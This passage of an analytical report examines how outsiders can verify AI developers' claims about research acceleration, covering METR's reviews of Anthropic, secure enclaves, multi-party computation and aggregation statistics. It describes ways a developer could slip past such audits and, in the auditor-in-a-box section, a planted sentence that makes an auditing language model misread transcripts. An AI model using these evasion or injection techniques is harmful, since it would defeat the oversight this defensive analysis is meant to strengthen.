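Other commentators mostly accepted a redacted report. Lorica lists the redactions and the wide range of estimates among its important limitations but still considers the central finding significant. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none. He also urges Congress to obtain the full version and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee would not be bound by Anthropic's agreement with METR and could publish what it received, so Anthropic would have good reason to resist handing over the breakdown of causes without firm limits on who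 could read it.

### A risk report that understated the pace

On the same day, METR published a second document that may be more important for detecting misreporting. Anthropic had released a Risk Report in August with a section on the dangers of automated research. METR read the public version, a private version and much of the other data from its review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat quotes it.

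If METR is right, this is misreporting, though it could easily have been an honest mistake. Of the three recent unreleased models, Model 2 finished training in July and the other two came later. Anthropic therefore had less evidence of acceleration when it wrote the report than METR had in October.

This was the second time in a year that a reviewer with access to private material was less satisfied than the company. The first came when METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report, which relied on a survey of 16 staff, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

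Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is two years of progress in one. Whether it has may depend on what the threshold counts. METR found that the total pace had roughly doubled, which would be about enough. If only the part of the increase caused by AI counts, which is 80%, the pace is 1.8 times the old one, slightly below the threshold. METR's estimates are far too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2, so the records can't settle the question while the policy's wording allows both readings.

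### Whose word a reader is taking

People outside both organisations can verify very little of this. The table sorts the main findings by what a reader must trust.

| Finding | What it rests on | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| How fast Anthropic's released models have improved | Tests that anyone with access to the models can run | Epoch AI's benchmarking already does |
| Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | METR's word, and McCandlish's admission that the company "redacted a lot" | The full report |
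| Benchmark progress has sped up 1.9 times | METR's calculation from scores that Anthropic supplied | Outside tests of the new models after their release |
| Faster growth in training compute isn't the cause | METR's reading of Anthropic's compute metrics | Cloud bills, or spending figures in a stock-market prospectus |
| AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration | METR's judgement, partly from redacted evidence | A second reviewer with the same access |
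| No significant bottleneck for 12 months | METR's judgement | Waiting |
| AI mostly assists researchers and seldom works alone | What Anthropic's staff told METR | A sample of agents' transcripts |
| Staff are 12 times as productive | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls | Timed trials with and without AI |

Readers have decent reasons to trust METR, which takes no payment from the companies it reviews and published a criticism of Anthropic's own risk report in the same week. But METR's honesty can't make up for a missing record. METR calculated the 1.9 from Anthropic's scores, so an error in those scores would carry over into the result.

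Outsiders may soon be able to make some of the checks in the table. Anthropic was planning to list its shares later in November, and listing documents can include spending on research compute, as those of MiniMax and Z.ai did. If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders can test them, but they would have to know which product corresponds to which codename and allow for changes between the internal model and the version on sale.

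McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. NDTV still described this as a plan after METR's report came out. The analysis would draw on many of the same records as METR's, so it would add little if it also found a factor of about two. A very different figure would be more informative, because METR has seen the underlying data and could ask Anthropic to explain the difference.

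## Can a secure enclave check the records without anyone reading them?

Anthropic kept some records even from METR because it considered them too sensitive. Many reasons for such refusals concern what human readers might remember or leak. A program that examined the records on a sealed machine and reported only whether a claim passed would avoid most of these risks. The technology exists, and AI developers have begun to try it on their models. Its biggest weakness for auditing is that the program can check only the records it receives, most of which the developer supplies.

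### An audit inside an enclave

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that runs an agreed program on data which the machine's operator and the other parties cannot read. Suppose an auditor wants to test the report that internal inference takes 15% of compute in every cell of the 15-cell example. The audit would go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program. It adds up the job log, compares each cell with the auditor's own estimate and outputs "pass" or "fail". Both sides read the source code and settle who gets the result.
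2. One of them starts the program in an enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud machine. The chip calculates a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that comes from the factory. This signed statement is the *attestation*.
3. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint before sending anything.
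4. The developer sends its job log and the auditor sends its estimates, both encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs its tests. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so an operator who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.
6. The agreed result leaves the enclave, which then shuts down and erases the rest.

The third step matters most, because an enclave will run a program written to deceive as reliably as any other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how each side can build the program from its public source code and compare fingerprints. Anyone else can do the same, so a single honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substituted program. Each side also sends the enclave a random number to include in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

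One pass-or-fail answer reveals very little about the log, but twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one value among about a million. A developer should therefore limit how many checks the enclave runs as well as the size of each output.

Running the program in an enclave slows it only slightly. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chip at under 5%, and Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured an added delay of less than 1% for a large language model with long inputs. Adding up a job log takes far less computing than either of those workloads.

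### Trials with Anthropic and Google

Agreeing on the program can take much longer than running it. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. OpenMined's software, PySyft, let each organisation submit code, review the other's and approve a joint run. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

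The test used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect either organisation's real secrets.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave, this time with real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw their questions or the model's answers.

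AVERI still had to take some things on trust. Google could not remove all the proprietary code from the model's software in time, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the system software and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so an auditor who suspected Google of misreporting would not accept it.

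In some ways a records audit would be easier. A program that adds up a job log contains no trade secrets, so both sides can read all of it. In the closest trial to such an audit, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders could use PySyft to investigate a language model's unpublished training data. Neither organisation was trying to mislead the other, so the trial shows little about how well the method would work on a developer that was trying to mislead its auditors.

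### A language model as the auditor

Arithmetic is enough to check a job log, but an auditor also needs to judge text such as agents' transcripts and work messages. The "auditor in a box" proposal would put an open language model inside the enclave to do this. The two sides would sign a plan that fixes the model, the questions it may answer and the form of the output. One filter would reject questions outside the plan, and another would check the answer before it leaves the enclave.

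A secure enclave could test Anthropic's R&D Automation Index quite directly. Claude graded the original tasks, so the enclave could run a different developer's open model on the same records and release only the share of work that AI "leads". If the tasks were a random sample of 1,000 and the true share were 26%, chance alone would usually move the result by less than 3 percentage points. If the new grader applies the scale correctly, that is precise enough to distinguish a true share of 26% from a true share of 19% that a slightly lenient grader had inflated to 26%.

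Because the model is open, a dishonest developer could practise on an identical copy until it finds a sentence that makes the model misread a transcript, then plant that sentence in the records. The proposal counters this by choosing among several models at random once the data are in, and by letting the auditor add a secret filter that looks for planted instructions. These measures should make the trick harder, but nobody has yet tested the design against a determined opponent. The prototype runs in a real enclave but is only a demonstration, and anyone can log in as either party.

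The model may also lack the context to answer. For example, working out how a developer's scheduling software divides up the chips might require documents that nobody thought to include. Under the proposal, a human evaluator with wide access therefore chooses the questions and returns regularly to check that the records still come from the systems the company really uses.

### Splitting the figures between several computers

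*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures, and it doesn't need special chips. Suppose three developers want to know the average share of compute they spend on internal inference. Their true figures are 15%, 30% and 30%. Each adds a random number to its figure, then sends the disguised figure to one organisation and the random number to another.

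| Developer | True figure (stays private) | Random number | Disguised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 8,412 | 8,427 |
| B | 30 | 3,377 | 3,407 |
| C | 30 | 6,105 | 6,135 |
| Total | 75 | 17,894 | 17,969 |

The organisations compare only their totals. Subtracting 17,894 from 17,969 gives 75, so the average is 25. Neither organisation can work out a single developer's figure without the other's help. In practice the random numbers are far larger than in this example. More elaborate versions can compare, sort and match records as well as add them.

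Employers in Boston have used this method for years. The city wanted to measure pay gaps, but companies feared lawsuits if their payroll data leaked, and outside organisations feared the liability of holding it. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) describes how Boston University solved the problem with a web page where employers could paste in a spreadsheet. The first use came two years after the idea, mostly because the companies needed convincing. The calculation takes little computing power, but a session typically stays open for two weeks so that everyone has time to submit.

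In 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 employers, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce, according to *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports that the gender gap had narrowed by 30% in a later round. Massachusetts has since chosen the same technology for statewide pay reports, which will use data from every employer with at least 100 staff, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*.

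The Boston study measures a whole city and was not meant to catch a lying employer. Lapets and colleagues warn that a participant's mistake affects the overall result and is difficult, often impossible, to correct. If one of 114 equally large employers entered its payroll in cents instead of dollars, the total would nearly double. Everyone would know something was wrong, but nobody could see whose entry caused it. A smaller error or a lie would enter the result unnoticed.

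Estonia's tax authority considered using the method to detect tax fraud. In 2013 it estimated that evasion of value-added tax (VAT) cost the country more than €220 million a year. The government wanted companies to report their invoices so that the authority could match sellers' records with buyers', but the president blocked the law, partly because the database would have held almost all of Estonia's business secrets. In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues built a prototype that would match the invoices without revealing them. The tax authority, a traders' association and a government registry agency would each hold one share of the data, and the authority would see only each company's risk score.

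The prototype flagged buyers who claimed more purchases from a seller than the seller had declared, and companies whose listed invoices made up too little of the sales total on their main tax return. It also marked the trading partners of suspicious companies as possible risks. Bogdanov and colleagues ran it on artificial data for up to 2,000 companies and estimated from the results that processing a real month, with 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, would take ten days on hardware costing about €20,000. The authority was processing its returns in three days without encryption.

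The trial used artificial data, so it couldn't measure how much fraud the system would find. The authority accepted that the protection was better than anything it had, but its analysts disliked having to show their tests to the other two organisations. After the president allowed a revised law to pass, the authority built an ordinary unencrypted system.

Slowness was probably not a fundamental obstacle. *Students and Taxes* (2016) describes how Estonian statisticians used the same technology in 2015 to link about ten million real tax records with half a million real education records. They were studying whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time. Checking an AI developer's monthly totals would be a much smaller job.

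### Proving a figure without showing the log

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can prove that a calculation is correct without handing over the data, even in encrypted form. For example, the developer gives the auditor a fingerprint of its job log, then proves that a log with this fingerprint exists and that internal inference makes up 15% of it. The developer's computer turns each step of the calculation into an equation, and the auditor tests a disguised version of the equations at random points that the developer can't predict. A calculation with a wrong step would almost certainly fail, and the values at those points reveal nothing about the log.

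Checking a proof is fast, but producing one can take thousands of times as much computing as the calculation itself, or more. That much computing would be prohibitive for a large AI model but not for a job log. If the sums on the log take one second and producing the proof takes 100,000 times as long, the developer's computer needs about 28 hours.

To produce the proof, the developer has to know all the inputs, including the auditor's estimates. This needn't matter if the auditor reveals the estimates only after receiving the log's fingerprint, because the developer can't then change the log to match them. Daily fingerprints would help with any method, since they would show whether anyone had rewritten an old log, but they can't reveal a label that was false when someone wrote it.

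| | Secure enclave | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden | The records of both sides, even from the machine's operator | Each party's figures | The developer's records |
| What the result proves | The agreed program ran on the records it received | The calculation is right if the participants followed the rules | The calculation is right for a log with a known fingerprint |
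| Whom or what to trust | The chip's maker and the machine's host | The organisations holding the shares not to pool them | The mathematics and the software |
| Cost | A few per cent more computing | Much more communication between computers | Far more computing for the developer |

An enclave is the most practical choice for auditing one company because it is fast and can run almost any test. Multi-party computation is better suited to comparing competitors, where nobody wants to hand a whole log to one machine.

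### Trusting the chip and the host

Users of an enclave must trust the chip's maker and the machine's host not to work together against them. The maker's lowest layer of software is also secret, so users can't inspect it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break commercial enclaves, particularly when the attacker has physical access to the machine.

The developer and the auditor would therefore each rather host the machine. If the developer hosts it, the records stay on its premises, but the auditor has to worry about a forged result, while if the auditor hosts it, the developer has to worry about theft. A cloud company could host it for both, although Amazon and Google, which run two of the largest clouds, own stakes in Anthropic. Cybernetica, the company behind the Estonian prototype, has designed a system for the EU's statistics office that combines enclaves with multi-party computation,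 which should reduce reliance on any one chip or host.

Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off. A developer that expected to fail the check could interrupt the run and blame a fault, so the developer and the auditor should agree beforehand that an unfinished run doesn't count as a pass.

### False records in the 15-cell example

An enclave can be very effective if the records are genuine. In the 15-cell example, the 30-point gap in the mislabelled cell is 6 standard deviations of the auditor's estimates.

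Fifteen comparisons give fifteen chances of a false alarm, so the program needs a stricter threshold than it would for one. It can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by flagging a cell only when the estimate exceeds the report by 2.71 standard deviations, or about 13.6 points. The probability of catching the mislabelled cell is then

$$P(Z > 2.71 - 6) = P(Z > -3.29) \approx 99.95\%,$$

where *Z* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An auditor who wanted to catch overstatements too would need a threshold of about 2.93, and would still catch this cell 99.9% of the time. Someone who read the whole log and applied the same test would do no better, so for this test the secrecy costs nothing.

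That result depends on an estimate made without the developer's help. Suppose the auditor instead estimates internal inference from the developer's count of agent sessions. The engineer who booked the agents' work as training also left those sessions out of the count, so the estimate is also about 15%. The two false figures agree, so the program reports a pass, and the attestation correctly confirms that the right program ran.

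| Source of the auditor's estimate | Average gap in the mislabelled cell | Probability that the check flags the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent records only | 30 points | More than 99.9% |
| Half independent, half falsified | 15 points | 63% |
| The same falsified records | None | 5% |

In the last case the check flags a dishonest developer no more often than an honest one. An enclave also would not have made METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace more reliable, because the company would have given the enclave the same benchmark scores.

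### Records the developer didn't make

The remedy is an independent anchor. The Estonian prototype used two. A buyer's list of purchases is a check on the seller's list of sales, and the total on the main tax return is a check on whether a company has left invoices out, although the company writes that return itself and could falsify both. Anchors for an AI developer would work in much the same way:

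| Anchor | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's bill | Jobs missing from the log | Jobs with the wrong label |
| Audited accounts | Payments to a provider the developer didn't mention | How the developer used the compute |
| Data-centre operator's measurements of power and network traffic | Agents' work recorded as training | Small amounts of mislabelling |
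| Customers' bills | An exaggerated share of compute for customers | The split between training and internal inference |
| Payroll tax filings | Missing or invented staff | What the staff did all day |

A cloud bill would not reveal the mislabelled cell, because the log lists the right number of chip-hours and its total matches the bill. The operator's measurements are more promising, because in a large training run thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm, whereas agents' work consists of many separate jobs that start and stop at different times. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference because it includes so much inference. It isn't clear that anyone could estimate the share to within 5 points for each programme and month, as the example assumes.

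Outside records are also not always independent. Google runs its own data centres, so a bill from Google's cloud business to Google DeepMind is an internal document. An auditor would need records from the electricity company or the chip suppliers instead. Whoever issues an outside record should sign it and send it straight to the enclave, because a developer could edit it before passing it on.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues include compute allocation among the information auditors should see. They propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which lets the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels weren't yet feasible. Enclaves bring the highest level closer only if someone can also supply good anchors.

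### Fixed tests and unexplained failures

A developer that has read the program can prepare for it. In the example, the developer could hide 2 points of inference in each of the 15 cells instead of 30 points in one, and so relabel the same amount of compute. Each gap would be only 0.4 standard deviations, and the chance of a flag would fall from over 99.9% to about 15%. The auditor could add a test for small gaps that all point the same way, but the developer would read that test too before agreeing to it.

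Keeping the auditor's estimates secret helps because it stops the developer from rehearsing with altered records until they pass. The auditor might also hide some of the tests. Trask and colleagues describe a way for one side to hide part of its code while the enclave guarantees that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The developer would know that a hidden test couldn't leak the developer's log, beyond what the final answer reveals. This method might also have satisfied Estonia's tax analysts, who wanted to keep their methods from the companies they were checking.

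A program can run only the checks that someone thought of beforehand, so even a secret test can't follow up on a surprising result. The Boston study shares this limitation, because its organisers must decide what to calculate before a session opens. METR, by contrast, could ask a new question each time it revised its view of Anthropic's bottlenecks.

A "fail" with no details is also hard to act on. Suppose one developer in ten misreports and the check catches every one, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 100 developers, it would flag 10 that misreported and 4 or 5 that were honest, so nearly a third of the failures would be false alarms. The genuine failures would include both careless and deliberate mislabeling, and the result would be the same for all of them.

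The auditor-in-a-box proposal would let a developer appeal without letting anyone read its records. The developer could suggest another question for the model to answer inside the enclave, such as whether the disputed jobs changed any model's weights. Training changes weights and ordinary inference does not, so the answer could clear a developer that had labelled the jobs correctly. If the answer doesn't settle the dispute, a person may have to read the records of the failed cell.

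## How much misreporting can hide in aggregated figures?

With aggregated reporting, outsiders see only totals, averages, ranges or indices, never individual entries. This is cheap and needs no special hardware, and developers already do it. OpenAI published two large sets of such figures within five days in November 2026. But a false entry for one programme in one month may hardly change a total, and that small change is the only evidence the auditor has.

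### Ways to make a figure coarser

| Method | Example | What it protects | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals over time or teams | One internal-inference share for the whole company and quarter | Which programme is growing, and when | A large error in one programme or month |
| Range | "10–20%" | The exact level | Any error that doesn't cross a boundary |
| Index | First quarter = 100 | The absolute level | An understatement by the same proportion every time |
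| Delay | Figures come out three months late | Current plans | Anything more recent |
| Added noise | The true figure plus a random number | The exact figure | Errors that are small compared with the noise |
| Industry-wide average | One figure for four developers | Each developer's own figure | Who misreported |

An index can hide a large falsehood. Suppose a developer's agents use 15% of its compute in one quarter and 30% a year later, and both times the developer records half of that compute as training. It would report 7.5% and then 15%. As an index, the true series and the false one both rise from 100 to 200, so the index is accurate even though half the agents' compute is missing.

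Adding noise deliberately makes each figure slightly wrong. The US Census Bureau adds random numbers to some of its published tables so that readers can't work out one household's answers. A developer could do the same with its compute shares, but the protection weakens if it publishes the same underlying figure repeatedly with fresh noise. Averaging nine releases cuts the noise's standard deviation from 3 percentage points to 1. Someone other than the developer should draw the random numbers, because the developer could keep drawing until it got a figure it liked.

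A delay only makes the auditor wait, because the figures are just as detailed when they arrive. The other methods permanently reduce the auditor's power to detect misreporting.

### From fifteen cells to one average

In the 15-cell example, an auditor who checks every cell for understatement and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate almost always detects the 30-point gap.

Now suppose the developer publishes only the company's average for the quarter. The calculation has three steps:

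1. The gap shrinks to 30/15 = 2 points.
2. The auditor's errors, with a standard deviation of 5 points per cell, partly cancel, so the error in the average is 5/√15 = 1.29 points.
3. A bell curve exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the auditor flags an estimate that is more than 1.645 × 1.29 = 2.12 points above the report.

The detection power is then

$$P\left(Z > 1.645 - \frac{2}{1.29}\right) = P(Z > 0.10) \approx 46\%.$$

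Averaging fifteen cells divides a gap in one of them by 15 but divides the error by only about 3.9, so a gap that was 6 times the error becomes about 1.5 times the error.

The developer could choose something in between. The next table uses thresholds adjusted to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% however many figures the auditor tests.

| What the developer releases | Gap (points) | Error (points) | Detection power | What a rival could learn |
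|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each programme, each month | 30 | 5 | Over 99.9% | Where the agents work, and when they moved |
| Each programme, whole quarter | 10 | 2.89 | 87% | Where the agents work |
| Whole company, each month | 6 | 2.24 | 71% | When their work increased |
| Whole company, whole quarter | 2 | 1.29 | 46% | The overall level |

Monthly company totals seem a good compromise here, because they raise the power from 46% to 71% without showing which programme the agents have joined, which is probably the more valuable secret. American auditing standards have long contained similar guidance for accountants. Monthly amounts generally reveal a misstatement of a given size better than annual ones, and figures for each line of business reveal it better than company-wide ones.

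The 46% also depends on the auditor's errors being independent. Suppose all fifteen estimates share an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, perhaps because the auditor misjudged how efficient the developer's models are. Each estimate also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the total in a cell is still 5 points, since 3² + 4² = 5². Averaging shrinks the separate errors to about 1 point but leaves the shared one at 3, and the power of the company-wide check falls to about 16%. The cell-by-cell check still catches the mislabelled cell almost every time, because a gap of 30 points is far larger than either error.

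### Noise, industry averages and ranges

Suppose the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to its quarterly average. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total error is √(1.29² + 3²) = 3.27 points, and the power is

$$P\left(Z > 1.645 - \frac{2}{3.27}\right) = P(Z > 1.03) \approx 15\%.$$

An average over four developers of equal size does slightly better. If the other three report honestly, the gap falls to 2/4 = 0.5 points. If the auditor has equally good estimates for all four, the error falls to 1.29/√4 = 0.65 points:

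$$P\left(Z > 1.645 - \frac{0.5}{0.65}\right) = P(Z > 0.87) \approx 19\%.$$

Even when this check succeeds, the auditor knows only that one or more of the four developers may have misreported. To find out which, the auditor would need the separate figures that the average was meant to keep confidential.

A developer that reports a range of 10–20% hides the difference between 15% and 17% without saying anything false, because both figures lie inside the range. If there were a boundary at 16%, the same difference of 2 percentage points would move the developer into the next range, so whoever sets the boundaries should do it before seeing the data.

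With the plain quarterly average, a developer reporting 15% could understate its company-wide internal inference share by 3.2 percentage points before the auditor had an 80% chance of noticing. That margin rises to 6.4 points with the four-developer average, 8.1 with noise and 8.2 with the range. With noise or the range, a developer could therefore use more than one and a half times as much internal inference as it reports and still have a 20% chance of escaping notice.

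### When an average is good enough

A developer that expects the auditor to see every cell can spread the falsehood evenly. If it understates internal inference by 2 points in all fifteen cells, the company's average is also 2 points too low, and an auditor who sees only that average still has a 46% chance of noticing. An auditor who sees every cell can do no better, because the most powerful test for an even shift is to average the gaps.

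Access to the cells still helps an auditor who doesn't know whether the developer has concentrated the misreporting or spread it evenly. Running both tests, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, catches concentrated misreporting about 99.9% of the time and evenly spread misreporting at least 34% of the time. Testing only the average catches either kind 46% of the time.

Spreading the misreporting across programmes and months also takes more people. Mislabelling work in five programmes for three months, instead of in one programme for one month, gives more employees a chance to notice and report it.

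An annual figure is a reasonable check on repeated misreporting but a poor one on misreporting in a single quarter. If the developer understates by 2 points in four successive quarters and the auditor's errors are independent, the annual average has an error of only 0.65 points and the power rises to 93%. If the year contains just one mislabelled cell, the annual gap is 0.5 points and the power is 19%.

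An industry-wide average can help detect misreporting that all developers share. If four developers all understate by 2 points because they fear the same regulation, comparing their figures with one another won't reveal it, but comparing their average with outside estimates will detect it 93% of the time. This again assumes that the errors in the outside estimates are independent. An error shared by all four estimates could easily produce a false alarm or conceal a real gap.

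### Confidential reports to a government

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They consider four metrics promising for this purpose: the distribution of compute usage, the capital share of R&D spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert research. They also suggest that companies could share sensitive metrics only with a select group, such as auditors or key government decision-makers.

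The chance of detecting misreporting depends heavily on who calculates the average. If each developer sends its own figures to an agency and the agency publishes only the average, officials can check each developer separately. In the example, they would have a 46% chance of detecting the misreporting, and they would know which developer was responsible. If an industry body averages the figures first, the chance falls to 19%, and officials would not know which developer was responsible. The public sees only the average in both cases.

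Totals are particularly unsuitable for reporting incidents. Suppose three developers each count ten attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and a fourth counts none. The industry total of 30 hides the fourth developer's zero, which an official would most want to ask about because that developer may not be looking for such attempts.

IFP recommends that frontier companies and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated AI research. It also wants Congress to legislate transparency about risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and the specifications for how models should behave. Whistleblower protections would usefully complement aggregated figures, because an engineer can see a mislabelled cell that is hidden in the published average. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, is the obvious candidate to receive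 confidential reports. IFP wants it to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a different sort of aggregate, a single score for each of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this score to compare their progress and to agree on safety standards. Developers typically guard such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and Pachocki accepts that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

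The score measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any post-training. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 40% gives 0.92. Repeating this for all *N* tokens in a test set and averaging the results gives the *log-perplexity*:

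$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}.$$

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives prediction-loss scores, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical (geometric-mean) probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, though OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

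Two days after the release, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the scores. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model.

Perplexity scores do not show that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because they leave out progress from post-training and reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, because OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from those two sources. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own warning that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

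OpenAI had published a much lower estimate of its pace four days earlier. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for the frontier since late 2024, which is 14 points a year. OpenAI's two estimates measure different things over different periods, and both may be accurate. But a developer that published only one of them could make its research look either explosive or nearly steady without stating a false number.

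The sevenfold ratio is also fragile because the earlier rate is so small. If log-perplexity had really been falling by 0.044 a year before 2026, the ratio would be about 3.5. Mowshowitz mentions a possible reason for such an error, which is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.91 under the old tokenizer would score 910/950 = 0.96 under the new one, although it predicts the passage equally well. This would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the later improvement look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set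 is small.

Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text instead of tokens would remove the dependence on the tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests this for comparing developers.

The test set, a fixed sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase that OpenAI kept out of training, raises a harder problem. If a developer trained its next model on more code of a similar kind, the model would score better on this sample even if it became no better at predicting anything else. Raschka cites the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work behind pre-training gains.

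Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, rejected this kind of measurement for a related reason. They trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss on a fixed text. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. These results come from small training runs and may not hold at OpenAI's scale, but they suggest that changes in training data are too important to ignore when reading OpenAI's curve.

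Outsiders also can't tell how much of the improvement AI caused. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the default explanation should be two years of ordinary human research producing results while OpenAI had spare compute to scale up its training. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, but OpenAI didn't publish that plot.

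An auditor could at least check the scores. Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, and got 0.819. An auditor with the same permission and supervised access to the 13 models could recalculate every score without learning how OpenAI trained any of them. The auditor would also need a list of models OpenAI left out.

Such checks would matter more if developers adopted Pachocki's proposal to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until safety monitoring improved. A developer approaching the limit would have a reason to report a worse score than its best model achieved, for instance by testing a version from earlier in the training run.

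The release has put some pressure on Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and suspects that the unredacted METR report contains equivalent scores for Anthropic's models. Calvin argues that the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI chose to publish its own. His argument is overstated, because OpenAI said it was accepting a competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz adds that securities law may be preventing Anthropic from publishing, because the company has just listed its shares and is in a quiet period until 14 December.

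### Choosing the statistic and the categories

Most figures about AI-led research depend on choices the developer makes, unlike perplexity, which has an agreed formula. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers agent use, the cost of agents relative to staff, researchers' time and experiments. Its figures are aggregates of roughly the records an auditor would want.

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that the median researcher's daily spending on agents reached $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. These figures put no upper limit on the total. The top tenth of researchers would add $3,000 to the company's daily average per researcher if they spent $30,000 a day on average, and $10,000 if they spent $100,000, without changing either published figure. A developer could therefore hide a small group of very heavy users while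 reporting both statistics truthfully.

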